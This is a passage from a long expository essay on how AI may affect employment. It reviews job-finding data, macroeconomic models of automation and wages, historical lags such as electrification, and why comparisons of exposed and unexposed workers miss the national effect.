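If 1.5 percent of workers lose their jobs each month and 30 percent of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at 4.8 percent. If only 25 percent find one, it settles at 5.7 percent, even though workers are losing jobs at the same rate. American data since late 2022 fit this pattern. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found that unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI because their workers were taking longer to find new jobs. The rate at which they left their old jobs had not risen faster than in other occupations.

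Changing occupation is also expensive. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that a switch costs a worker the equivalent of 29 percent of a year's pay, based on a national survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. Someone in a shrinking occupation may reasonably stay until higher pay elsewhere would cover that cost, and older workers have fewer years in which to recover it. Retraining helps by lowering the cost. Althoff and Reichardt's model assumes that anyone who decides to move starts the new job at once, so it leaves out the long searches that Kaymak finds.

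### Working less by choice

Higher incomes can also reduce employment. Someone who works 40 hours a week at $20 an hour earns $800. If technology raises the wage to $22, a 38-hour week pays $836, so the person can have more money and more free time. Economists call this an income effect. The higher wage also encourages people to work more, because each hour pays more, and either effect can be stronger.

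Income that does not come from work gives people no such reason to work more. If AI makes a household's shares more valuable, or a government pays everyone a basic income from AI profits, people can afford to work less, while an extra hour of work pays no more than before. If one partner in a couple then stops working, employment falls by one, just as it would after a layoff.

The extra time may go to raising children. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which AI makes families richer, they have slightly more children, and the children take time from paid work. If each child takes a tenth of a parent's available time, a rise from 1.6 to 1.7 children cuts paid hours by about 1.2 percent, even though hourly pay has risen. In the model, the wage falls only if AI can replace labour much more easily than is usually estimated. The net employment effect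 could therefore be negative even if the technology displaced hardly anyone and left most of the people concerned better off.

### What models of the whole economy conclude about AI

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) gives the lowest well-known estimate of AI's economic effect. Its conclusion and those of the three models with fixed employment differ widely, and one or two assumptions account for most of each result.

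| Model | Main conclusion | Assumption that drives it | Total employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | AI adds less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth | AI profitably takes on about 5% of tasks in ten years | Not estimated |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Average wages rise by 28%, or by 0.3% with adoption costs | What AI will be able to do, and how costly it is to adopt | Fixed |
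| Korinek and Suh | Wages rise for ever, or collapse | Whether some tasks always stay beyond machines | Fixed |
| Restrepo | Labour's share of income falls to zero but total wages do not fall | Computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources | Fixed |

Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem. For a technology that cuts the cost of tasks, the productivity gain equals the share of tasks affected, weighted by their value, multiplied by the average cost saving. Acemoglu estimates that AI will profitably affect about 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years and cut their total cost by about 14 percent. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over the decade. GDP rises by more, between 1.1 and 1.6 percent according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms also invest in more capital.

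A small productivity gain does not imply a small effect on jobs. In the task model, a technology that takes over 4.6 percent of tasks and saves little on each is a so-so technology, with a displacement effect several times its productivity effect while capital is fixed. The estimate also rests on early evidence, from assessments of which tasks language models could help with in 2023 and timings of workers using the chat assistants of that period. Under the same formula, if AI affects five times as many tasks at the same saving, the productivity gain is five times as large.

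Althoff and Reichardt assume a much more capable technology than Acemoglu does. They asked several language models to rate what AI could do to each of 19,530 work tasks under slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the moderate scenario, AI saves a quarter of working time on average and can do 22.4 percent of tasks alone. Using that share in Acemoglu's formula, with his estimate of the saving unchanged, raises the productivity gain from 0.66 percent to 3.2 percent. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because Acemoglu counts only tasks that firms will find worth automating within ten years.

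Althoff and Reichardt also separate three things AI can do. It can make workers faster, take over tasks, or simplify tasks so that less skilled people can do them. In the moderate scenario, faster work adds 22 percent to average wages, automation adds 8 percent, and simplification subtracts 3 percent because people who do easier tasks learn less on the job. Simplification is also the main reason inequality falls. The ratio of the 90th-percentile wage to the 10th-percentile wage drops by 13, 24 and 33 percent in the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

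Simplifying the work in an occupation can raise employment while lowering pay, because more people become able to do it. In the model, employment in architecture and engineering grows strongly, while average wages there fall relative to other occupations. Employment growth in an exposed occupation therefore does not necessarily mean that employers value the work more.

In Althoff and Reichardt's model, average wages rise by 28 percent if adopting AI has no cost, but by only 0.3 percent if it does. They set the cost at roughly a quarter of a worker's output so that the model matches the share of American workers who used generative AI at work in 2024. They regard the 0.3 percent estimate as conservative, since using AI should become easier with time. Their average result therefore depends more on how easily firms can put AI to use than on anything in the way they model workers' skills. Neither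 figure measures how many people would be out of work during the change, when some occupations lose more than half their employment.

### When AI can also do the new tasks

In the task model, people recover from automation by moving into new tasks that machines cannot do. Korinek and Suh doubt that such tasks will always exist. They break work into basic mental operations and treat a new job as a new combination of them. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, combines deciding what one wants, drafting a request, reading the output and judging whether to try again. If machines can do every basic operation, they can also do any new job built from those operations.

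Machines in this model take over tasks in order of complexity, which Korinek and Suh suggest measuring by the computing power each task needs. Wages depend on a race between automation and capital accumulation. The adjustment of capital also determined the sign of the wage effect in the task model. A small version of Korinek and Suh's model illustrates the race with one unit of labour and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, which makes each task hard to replace with others. A unit of capital does as much work as a unit of labour on any automated task. Without machines, workers would earn a wage of 1.

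| Share of tasks automated | Wage with 3 units of capital | Wage with 12 units of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.41 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 5.22 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Wages rise at first because machines produce plenty of the automated tasks, which makes the work that only people can do scarce and valuable. With 3 units of capital, this advantage disappears once machines can do 75 percent of tasks, because so few tasks are left for people that labour is no longer scarcer than capital. People then earn what a machine would earn for the same work. With 12 units, the advantage lasts until machines can do about 92 percent of tasks. Full automation brings the wage back to 1 however much capital there is.

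Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios along these lines. If a constant fraction of the remaining tasks is automated each year and some always remain, output and wages grow indefinitely at about the pace of the past century. If AI reaches full automation within 20 years, or within five, output grows up to ten times faster and wages collapse. In the fourth scenario, a burst of automation takes over many tasks and then slows, so wages collapse but later recover as capital catches up, much as the wage at 75 percent rises from 1.00 in the middle column to 5.22 in the right-hand one.

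Restrepo also assumes that AI can do all valuable work, but asks how much computing power that takes. If replicating an hour of a lawyer's hardest work takes computing power that rents for $30, nobody will pay the lawyer more than $30 an hour. The lawyer can still earn that much, because hiring the lawyer frees the computing power for something else. Wages then stop growing while the economy continues to grow with its stock of computing power. If workers' total pay stays at 60 while the economy grows from 100 to 6,000, their share falls from 60 percent to 1 percent.

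Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. A group of workers could withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market must pay them at least that much. The proof fails if production also needs land, energy or other scarce resources, because the people in the zone would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo expects the resulting loss to be limited, since AI could help expand the supply of land and energy.

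This guarantee is compatible with Korinek and Suh's collapse because the two use different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that uses no computing power, which corresponds to the 0 percent row of the table. Workers today already use many machines. If their present wage is nearer the table's 5.22 than its 1.00, a fall to 1.00 would be a disaster for them but would not breach the guarantee.

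The guarantee applies to the total, not to each occupation. Restrepo finds that if computing power limits automation, pay adjusts gradually and total wages keep rising. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, pay for a skill can drop suddenly when AI masters the last task that requires it. Everyone stays employed in the model, but real employers rarely cut pay that far overnight, so many people would probably lose their jobs after such a drop.

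### Whether past recoveries of employment are evidence

Employment recovered after mechanised spinning, electricity and computers, but economists disagree about whether these cases are any guide to the effects of AI that could also do the newly created tasks.

Those who expect labour demand to recover can point out that in every earlier wave of technological change, people could list the jobs at risk but not the jobs to come. Nobody in 1940 could have named the web designer, so we should expect to be unable to name the jobs of 2050 whether or not they are coming. Those who expect a recovery can add that it never required people to be better than machines at anything, only that machines had something more valuable to do. Benzell and Fradkin discuss this argument, which holds that even an AI vastly more capable than people would gain from leaving some work to them, in *Will Super-Intelligence's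 Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Restrepo's model supports part of the argument. People in the model continue to earn wages, and AI may never take over work such as hospitality or live performance because computing power is worth more elsewhere.

The best reply is that every recovery so far took place while people could do many things that machines could not. An economy in which some tasks will always need people and an economy heading for full automation can look alike for a century, with wages rising steadily in both. In the right-hand column of the table, pay rises all the way to 75 percent automation, so workers' experience up to that point would not have warned them about the last row. Warsh makes the related point that electricity and the internal combustion engine led to further inventions but did not themselves produce ideas.

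The reply is right that a record from one kind of economy cannot rule out the other, but it does not show that AI will reach the last row. As long as people keep a substantial share of tasks to themselves, past recoveries remain relevant evidence. The argument that machines have more valuable uses implies only that people can earn some wage, which may be below the legal minimum or less than they are willing to work for.

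It is not yet known whether people will keep enough tasks. Acemoglu, who expects modest effects from AI, told MIT that we do not yet know where the new tasks for people will come from. Korinek and Suh suggest that societies could reserve some work for people, such as that of judges and priests, even after machines can do it. In their model, wages keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, which would have to employ far more people than courts and churches do today.

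## Why job losses tend to be recorded before job gains

Even if enough new work eventually appears to replace the old, it may come years later, and anyone who measures employment in between will find a loss. New jobs take longer to create than old ones take to cut, and official statistics miss some of the new jobs at first.

### From a new tool to a first hire

The household goods firm could start using its AI system within a month because it already had customers, a queue of enquiries and a standard for a good answer. Its repair service had none of these, so someone had to find out whether customers would pay for repairs, then rent premises, find parts and persuade the directors to fund it. That work needs few employees, and a founder who does it alone may draw no salary and so not appear in payroll data.

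*AI and the Two Margins of Work*, by Mark Esposito and Liu Zhang, models this delay as a pipeline. AI makes projects cheaper to start, so people start more of them, and some of the unfinished ones become working products each year. In the main version of the model, about 16 percent of unfinished projects reach the market in a year, founders abandon another 5 percent, and 5 percent of working products close. If AI prompts 100 extra projects a year, these rates imply about 7 extra products on sale after one year, 27 after two and 130 after five.

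Existing firms can also be slow to expand. A firm that saves labour needs fewer people immediately, but it sells more only after it cuts its prices and customers respond. Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, studied US data on all kinds of technological improvement and found that hours worked fell within the year of an improvement and rose up to two years later. They think the likely reason is that prices adjust slowly, and cite an Italian study in which improvements reduced the use of labour and other inputs only at firms that seldom changed their prices. Economists who identify technological improvements by a different method have disputed the result, and some find that hours rise at once.

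Some gains come first. Companies hire people to build a data centre before the AI systems inside it replace anyone.

### The electrified factory

The best-known case of a long delay is electrification. Devine (1983) recounts in *From Shafts to Wires* that American factories first used electric motors in about 1883. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. At first, manufacturers replaced only the engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. Later they used a motor for each group of machines, and finally one for each machine. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a lighter single-storey building, and alter one department without stopping the rest.

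The economist Paul David used this history in a 1990 article to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. His main reason for the delay, quoted in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), was "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of factory drive in 1900. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share rose from just over half in 1919 to nearly 80 percent in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s.

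These delayed productivity gains did not bring more factory work. Devine's figures show manufacturing output rising by 64 percent between 1919 and 1929 while hours worked fell by 5 percent. In the previous decade, when electrification was still bringing only small gains, hours had risen by 25 percent. If electricity created jobs on balance in the 1920s, it must have done so outside manufacturing. Other changes also affected factory employment. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that real hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to save labour.

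The national gains may have come late partly because cheap electricity did, which is a simpler explanation than the slow redesign of factories. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) compares industries that needed a lot of power with industries that needed little, in counties near early hydroelectric plants and counties farther away. Near the plants, where electricity was cheap, the power-intensive industries were already pulling ahead in productivity by 1900. By 1920 their advantage had grown by about 10 percent more than in other counties.

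Fiszbein and colleagues also find that employment grew along with productivity where firms were small, but not where they were large. They argue that large firms faced less elastic demand and kept more of the saving as profit. Electrification therefore provides no standard waiting time for a general-purpose technology. AI reaches most firms over an existing internet connection, so distance from the supply should delay its adoption much less than it delayed the adoption of electricity.

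### Investment that the accounts miss

Reorganising a business around a new technology is an investment, but national accounts often leave out what it produces. Suppose a firm's 100 workers make 100 units a year, and it moves 10 of them to redesigning its processes around an AI system. Measured output falls to 90 units with the same 100 workers, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the 10 have built something valuable. When they return to their old work, the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity rises by 28 percent in a year, which overstates the improvement because part of the increase is the return on the uncounted investment.

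Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern for the shape of the measurement error, which dips and then rises. They estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm buys $1 million of computers and its market value rises by $3 million, they attribute the other $2 million mainly to the training, software and new processes that accompanied the computers. By this estimate, US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figures showed. The method relies on investors valuing firms correctly, but high share prices can also reflect market power or excessive optimism.

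The J-curve describes productivity, and jobs need not follow the same path. The 10 people redesigning the firm's processes are on its payroll, so they appear in employment statistics even though what they make is missing from output statistics. Their work can even support employment during the dip. The J-curve does show that weak productivity figures are poor evidence that a technology is having no effect.

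### New firms in the computing era

Esposito and Zhang look for a similar sequence in employment as computers spread. Both work at micro1, which supplies AI laboratories with people to train and evaluate their models, so their employer sells one of the kinds of new work the paper discusses.

Esposito and Zhang use Census data to divide US employers by when they first hired anyone. Firms that first hired in 1978 or later had 2.6 million employees in 1978 and 45.7 million in 1998, when they accounted for 42 percent of payroll employment. Meanwhile, employment at older firms fell from 67.7 million to 62.0 million. Many of the new jobs lasted, since a typical year's new firms still had about 80 percent of their original employment after five years.

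New firms replace old ones in any economy, so the entrants' 42 percent share is not an effect of computers. If total employment never changed and the firms that existed at the start lost 3 percent of their remaining jobs to newcomers each year, newcomers would hold 46 percent of all jobs after 20 years, without any new technology. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the entrants' share does not by itself identify an effect of technology.

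Their comparison of industries is a better test. They score the exposure of 84 industries by how closely the automation patents of the 1980s matched the jobs people did there in 1980, using the patent measures of Autor and colleagues. They compare industries within the same broad sector and count firms as entrants if they first hired in 1977 or later. The table shows the difference in employment associated with one standard deviation more exposure, as a percentage of the industry's total employment in 1978, with standard errors in brackets.

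| | Change by 1982 | Change by 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Existing firms | −4.95 (1.84) | −9.39 (6.57) |
| Entrants | +0.82 (1.28) | +5.94 (7.17) |
| All firms | −4.13 (2.13) | −3.46 (9.77) |

An estimate is usually considered distinguishable from zero if it is at least about twice its standard error. Only the early loss at existing firms meets this standard, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 8.6 points. The total for 1982 narrowly misses it. For entrants in 1998, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 20, so the data cannot show that new firms later made up for the early losses.

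Even the early loss is open to doubt. The United States was in a deep recession in 1982, which may have hit the exposed industries harder for reasons unrelated to automation. When Esposito and Zhang measure exposure by how much routine mental work an industry involved, the early loss disappears. The later gain at new firms appears only when industries are compared within the same sector. Across all sectors, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure had 17.6 points less employment at new firms by 1998, a statistically significant difference.

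### How deep the dip might be

The same paper simulates how the delays would affect total hours of paid work. Esposito and Zhang assume that AI makes computing 50 percent more efficient and cuts the basic effort of starting a project by a quarter. Firms can use the cheaper method at once, but sales of their existing products close only about 20 percent of the gap to their new best level each year.

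| Time for the efficiency gain to arrive | Largest fall in hired hours | Years until hours recover |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 4.58% | 3.1 |
| 2 years | 1.09% | 4.3 |
| 5 years | 0.40% | 6.1 |
| 7 years | 0.23% | 6.9 |
| 10 years | 0.07% | 7.3 |

A sudden productivity gain immediately cuts hours worked by 4.6 percent. If the same gain is spread over seven years, hours fall by about a quarter of a percent, because existing firms expand their sales while they are still saving labour.

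In the model, hours fall early on mainly because existing products expand slowly. If they could expand at once, a sudden gain would reduce hours by only 0.07 percent, even though new products would still take years to develop. New products matter more for the recovery. If existing products never expanded, hours would take about 11 years to recover.

The model probably understates the job losses from a sudden gain, because it lets real wages fall by 9 percent at once, much faster than employers usually cut pay. The long-run result depends on how much less people choose to work as they become richer. In the main version, hours after 15 years are 0.3 percent higher than they would have been without the AI gain. They are 2.4 percent higher if income doesn't affect how much people want to work, and 0.5 percent lower if it has a stronger effect than in the main version. None of these figures is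 a forecast, because Esposito and Zhang chose the size of the gain and the speed of adjustment instead of estimating them.

Slow recording would make the dip in employment look deeper than it is. Founders and contractors may do new work for years before any of it is recorded on a payroll. If the statistics include the new hours one to three years late, the seven-year dip of 0.23 percent appears as 0.6 to 1.0 percent, and the recovery appears between years 8 and 12 instead of in year 7.

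Some of the missing work may be in businesses without employees. Their number grew by 1.56 million in the United States in 2024, while private payrolls gained 0.89 million jobs. Esposito and Zhang estimate that the new businesses are equivalent to about 1.3 million jobs, by comparing the average business's receipts with average pay. That is probably too high, because receipts include the owner's costs, most of these businesses are part-time, and new ones presumably earn less than established ones. The figures also don't link the increase to AI. Payroll data leave out some losses too, such as jobs that a firm would have created for graduates if it hadn't adopted AI.

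### The net reinstatement ratio

To track whether new work is making up for automated work, Esposito and Zhang propose a net reinstatement ratio:

ratio = paid hours in activities added since a base year ÷ paid hours that automation has removed from established work

If automation has removed 1,000 hours of work a week and new activities employ people for 900, the ratio of hours added to hours removed is 0.9. Researchers could look for new activities in job adverts, job titles and records of the tasks people do, but they would also need to know how many paid hours each activity uses. The hours removed are harder to measure, because researchers would have to estimate how many hours people would have worked without the automation.

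Historically, the ratio of jobs in new kinds of work to jobs lost depends heavily on how losses are counted. About 32.4 million full-time workers in 2018 had job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1990, by Lin's method of spreading workers evenly across titles. Dividing this by the jobs lost in occupations that shrank gives a ratio of 2.92. Counting every occupation that grew more slowly than total employment as a loss lowers the ratio to 1.09. Neither denominator measures what automation displaced. The numerator is probably too high, because Lin's method overstates employment in new titles. Correcting it in line with the direct count by Autor and colleagues would reduce the 1.09 to about 0.6.

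A ratio below one would not prove a net loss of jobs, because the ratio leaves out the extra work from selling more of existing products. In the household goods example, the AI system displaced 100 support staff. The repair service, a new activity, added 40 jobs, and the AI supplier's 30 might also count as new, so the ratio is at most 0.7. Yet the country had gained a net 25 jobs by the third year, because the warehouse, restaurants and shops had also hired people.

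### A forecast needs a date and a size

Job flows since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 do not yet show a pattern by AI exposure. Esposito and Zhang score 72 industries by the share of their work that a language model could help people do in half the time. Up to the first quarter of 2026, an industry with one standard deviation more exposure lost 1.1 points more employment at existing workplaces and gained 0.2 points more at new ones, with a standard error of 1.9 for each estimate.

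This result fits the seven-year version of their model, in which the dip is too small to show up in these data. As they acknowledge, it would also appear if AI had no effect on payroll employment. The figures are, however, evidence against a sudden gain of the size they assumed, because total employment has shown no break comparable to a 4.6 percent fall in hours.

Studies cited in the paper find that firm formation rose by 10 to 20 percent in the industries where AI seems most useful for starting a business. These new firms could begin hiring later. But one of the studies finds that they are smaller than usual. AI may be doing work that their first employees would have done, and if so, many of them may never hire much.

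The claim that job gains will come later cannot be tested until someone says when they will come and how large they will be. Without a stated date, a forecaster can assume a longer lag whenever the gains do not appear. Electrification suggests a wait of four decades, while Basu and colleagues find a lag of up to two years. The economist Morin describes a view in which labour-saving technology outpaces demand for five to ten years.

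Even Esposito and Zhang's model, which gives both a date and a size for the dip, is hard to test. If the seven-year path began with ChatGPT, the low point came around September 2026 and hours should recover around September 2029. If it began with GPT-2 in February 2019, when they start counting the spread of generative AI, the low point came in late 2022 and the recovery was complete by the end of 2025. At its deepest, the dip is equivalent to roughly 350,000 US jobs, no more than private employment can gain or lose in an ordinary quarter.

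Firms may also cut jobs because they expect AI to do the work later. If the AI then fell short and they rehired, the statistics would show losses followed by gains even though the technology had created no new work.

A useful forecast would name a group, a date and an effect large enough to measure. With a standard error of 1.9 points, for example, the job-flow data could not reliably detect a gain of less than about 4 points at new workplaces. Esposito and Zhang predict that the effects of AI will appear within occupations, and in the hiring of newcomers to exposed jobs, before they appear in industry totals. That prediction can be tested sooner, but it concerns only the losses, because newcomers would struggle to find work in exposed jobs whether or not new jobs were coming.

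## Why comparing exposed and unexposed workers does not give the national effect

Researchers would use difference-in-differences to test Esposito and Zhang's prediction about newcomers to exposed jobs. The method can detect effects far too small to see in national totals. But it measures a gap between two groups, and the same gap can occur whether total employment is rising or falling.

### One estimate, several national effects

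A hypothetical country has one million workers in occupations exposed to AI and another million in a comparison group, and only AI affects employment in either group. If AI cuts employment by 2 percent in the exposed group and raises it by 1 percent in the other, comparing the groups gives an estimate of −3 percentage points. The country has lost 20,000 jobs and gained 10,000, a net loss of 0.5 percent. But if employment rises by 1 percent in the exposed group and 4 percent in the other, the estimate is again −3 points, and the country has gained 50,000 jobs.

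| Exposed group | Comparison group | Estimate | Net effect on the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | −1% | −3 points | −2.5% |
| −2% | +1% | −3 points | −0.5% |
| 0 | +3% | −3 points | +1.5% |
| +1% | +4% | −3 points | +2.5% |

In the third row, the exposed group has lost no jobs to AI, but the estimate is the same as in the first row, where both groups shrink.

A common way to turn such an estimate into a national figure is to multiply it by the number of exposed workers. Here that gives a loss of 30,000 jobs, or 1.5 percent of total employment. This is correct only if AI has no effect on the comparison group. In general,

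net effect = change that AI causes in the comparison group + exposed share of employment × estimate

With half of all workers exposed and an estimate of −3 percent, the second term is −1.5 percent, so the country gains jobs only if AI raises employment in the comparison group by more than 1.5 percent.

Comparing exposed and unexposed workers leaves out AI's effect on both groups, called the common effect or missing intercept. *The Missing Intercept* (Wolf 2023) uses the latter term for the same gap in research on consumer and business spending. If one plots each group's employment change against its exposure and draws a line through the points, the slope shows how much worse the more exposed groups did, and the intercept is the change for a group with no exposure. The line always has an intercept, but it combines AI's common effect with the effects of population growth, interest rates and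 everything else that affected both groups.

SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, reports that since 2022 the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. It concludes that the labour market is softening in general and that AI is not driving the losses. The figures are evidence against an effect that falls mainly on exposed workers. But they don't show what caused the rise of about 0.8 points that the two groups share, and they would look the same if AI had caused a quarter of it.

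Estimates that show higher employment with AI have the same limitation. Johnston and Makridis, in *AI, Output, and Employment*, use records covering nearly all US employers. They find that where AI probably needs a person to work with it, employment rises 4 percent with one standard deviation more exposure. They describe this as an aggregate effect, but it is a difference between more and less exposed industries in each state, and some of the extra workers may have come from less exposed industries. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, also find higher employment where workers use AI more, but their estimates are imprecise and they call them descriptive.

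*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records to calculate a 19 percent shortfall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations. This shortfall is likewise relative to less exposed workers of the same age.

### When the effects spill into the comparison group

An effect common to exposed and unexposed workers would cancel out of the comparison even if the two groups had no dealings with each other. In practice they share employers, customers and a labour market, so what happens to exposed workers also changes employment among unexposed workers. This contamination distorts the estimate in a different way, because the unexposed group no longer shows what would have happened without the technology.

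Suppose 20,000 of a million exposed workers lose their jobs to AI, and 12,000 of them find work in the comparison group's occupations, which also employ a million people. Employment falls by 2 percent in the exposed group and rises by 1.2 percent in the comparison group, so the estimated effect is −3.2 percentage points. Multiplying this by the million exposed workers gives a loss of 32,000 jobs, but the country has lost only 8,000. The calculation double-counts the 12,000 people who changed occupation, once as a loss in the exposed group and again as a gain in the comparison group.

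The direction of the error depends on whether the spillover adds jobs to the comparison group or removes them.

| Spillover | Jobs in the comparison group | National loss, if scaled up from the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced workers take jobs there | Rise | Too large |
| Customers who dislike automated service switch to it | Rise | Too large |
| Households spend their savings from cheaper goods there | Rise | Too large |
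| Customers leave it for cheaper, automated competitors | Fall | Too small |
| Laid-off workers spend less there | Fall | Too small |

The fourth row is what happened to the competitors of French firms that bought robots.

Contamination can also reverse the sign of an estimate. *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects* (Minton and Mulligan, 2024) describes an industry in which some suppliers become more productive and the extra output lowers the price for everyone. For example, suppose 100 farms each sell 100 units at $10, and the elasticity of demand is 0.5. Half of them get a better fertiliser and grow 20 percent more. Total output rises by 10 percent, and the price falls to $8.26. The farms with the fertiliser now earn $992 each and the others $826, so comparing the two groups shows a gain of $166. If all the farms had used the fertiliser, the price would have fallen to $6.94 and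 each farm would have earned $833, which is $167 less than the $1,000 it earned before.

The same could happen to freelance translators. Those who use AI may earn more than those who don't, while translators as a whole earn less than they would have without AI, if customers do not buy much more translation.

A smaller trial does not solve the problem. If only one of the 100 farms had the fertiliser, the price would hardly move and the other farms would be a clean comparison group. The comparison would correctly measure the gain to a single farm, about $199, but would not measure the loss when everyone adopts. Some development economists therefore recommend larger experiments. Minton and Mulligan doubt that these help in a market without barriers, because the effect on the comparison group grows with the number of suppliers treated.

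The problem also occurs in labour markets. Minton and Mulligan cite an experiment by Crépon and colleagues (2013) in which the gains to unemployed people who received help finding work could come at the expense of those who did not. Minton and Mulligan suggest several comparison groups at different distances from the treated one, since spillovers fade with distance if there are barriers between markets. For farms, the distant group could be growers in a country that does not trade with the treated growers' country. For AI, it is hard to think of workers who are distant enough to be unaffected but similar enough to be a useful comparison.

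### Robots in American towns

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, use a model to turn a comparison of places into a national estimate. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work, and followed them from 1990 to 2007. American firms added about one industrial robot per thousand workers in that period. Data on robots exist by industry but not by commuting zone, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries. A zone with many car factories counts as highly exposed because the car industry has the most robots.

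American firms may also have bought robots for reasons that affect jobs directly, such as union demands for higher pay. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore predicted American adoption from the robots that the same industries installed in five European countries. They also checked that the most exposed zones were not already following different trends between 1970 and 1990.

They found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a zone's employment rate, the share of its population in work, by 0.39 percentage points relative to other zones, and hourly wages by 0.77 percent. That is about six jobs for each robot, including jobs lost because laid-off workers spent less in local shops. In a related estimate, manufacturing accounts for 0.16 points of a 0.45-point fall in the employment rate. Most of the rest was in businesses that serve local people, such as construction, retail and personal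 services. A study that compared factory workers with shop workers in the same town would have subtracted the shop workers' losses and made the robots look less harmful.

Comparing whole zones captures these local spillovers but misses those that cross zone boundaries. When robots in Michigan make cars cheaper, buyers in Oregon have more money to spend on other things. Shareholders across the country receive part of the extra profit and spend it where they live. Both effects raise employment in places without robots, which are the comparison group, so the local estimate overstates the national loss.

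Nobody can observe how many jobs in Oregon exist because cars became cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate such effects from a model in which zones trade with one another and share the income from capital. They take most of its parameters from other research, assuming for example that a robot cuts the cost of a task by about 30 percent and does the work of three people. They choose the remaining two, how readily people work more when pay rises and how easily the supply of robots expands, so that the model reproduces the local estimates.

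In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.20 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 percent. About 120,000 robots were added between 1993 and 2007. Multiplying the local estimate by this number gives a loss of 756,000 jobs, but the model gives a loss of about 400,000.

Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about the national figures than the local ones. They report that reasonable changes to the borrowed parameters make little difference. The model also implies that robot use should have grown by 136 percent, and the actual figure of 139 percent gives it some independent support. The period matters too. With data up to 2014, the national fall in the employment rate is 0.15 points and the national fall in wages is 0.67 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that wages kept falling in the affected zones while some of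 the lost employment came back.

### AI before ChatGPT

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) applies much the same method to AI and estimates a national effect of the opposite sign to the local one. It covers 2010 to 2021, before generative AI spread, and counts machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and automated guided vehicles as AI. A zone's exposure depends on its mix of industries and the share of firms in each industry that reported using these technologies in a Census Bureau survey. The instrument combines the zone's 1990 industry mix with the share of firms using AI in the same industries in the European Union.

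One standard deviation more exposure lowered a zone's employment rate by 0.976 percentage points and its average annual pay by 2.34 percent, relative to other zones. The employment estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of roughly 0.2 to 1.8 points. Exposure did not predict changes in employment between 1980 and 2010, which makes it less likely that the more exposed zones were simply in long-term decline.

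A standard deviation in adoption is small here, about 1.3 adopting firms per thousand. One more adopting firm per thousand therefore has a local effect of about −0.75 points. In Huang's baseline model, the same increase raises the national employment rate by 0.14 points and wages by 0.99 percent.

| | Robots, 1990–2007 | AI, 2010–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase considered | One robot per thousand workers | One adopting firm per thousand firms |
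| Local employment rate, relative to other zones | −0.39 points | −0.75 points |
| National employment rate | −0.20 points | +0.14 points |
| Difference, which the model supplies | +0.19 points | +0.89 points |
| Assumed cost saving | 30% | 27% |
| Income from capital and profits | +1.87% | +29.57% |

The area data identify only the first of the three employment rows. Huang chose the model's parameters to reproduce the local estimates exactly, so the match is not evidence that the national figure is right. The national figure depends on the model's assumptions about trade between zones, competition between firms, and how people divide extra income between spending and leisure.

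The two studies assume similar cost savings, so the savings do not explain why one finds a negative national effect and the other a positive one. The last row of the table suggests a reason. In Huang's model, income from capital and profits rises by nearly a third, and much of the new spending creates jobs that AI does not do. When one more firm in a thousand adopts AI, total output in the model rises by 5.45 percent, more than two years of ordinary American growth, which is hard to believe. The survey may miss a lot of AI use, in which case each recorded adopter stands for several others. If it does not, the model probably exaggerates the gain in income, and therefore in jobs.

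Huang leaves the sign of the effect open. The baseline saving of 27 percent comes from two experiments with later, generative AI systems, in which people wrote documents 40 percent faster and handled customer enquiries 15 percent faster. Huang considers this figure optimistic for the AI of the 2010s. For savings below 30 percent, the national effect of one more adopting firm per thousand ranges from −0.20 to +0.15 points, or roughly 400,000 jobs lost to 300,000 gained. When savings are low, AI is a so-so technology and reduces employment.

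Huang also assumes that workers cannot move between zones and that changing jobs costs nothing. The second assumption probably makes the national figure too favourable in the first few years. Huang notes that the costs of changing jobs could lower both wages and employment in the short run.

### Other ways to recover the common effect

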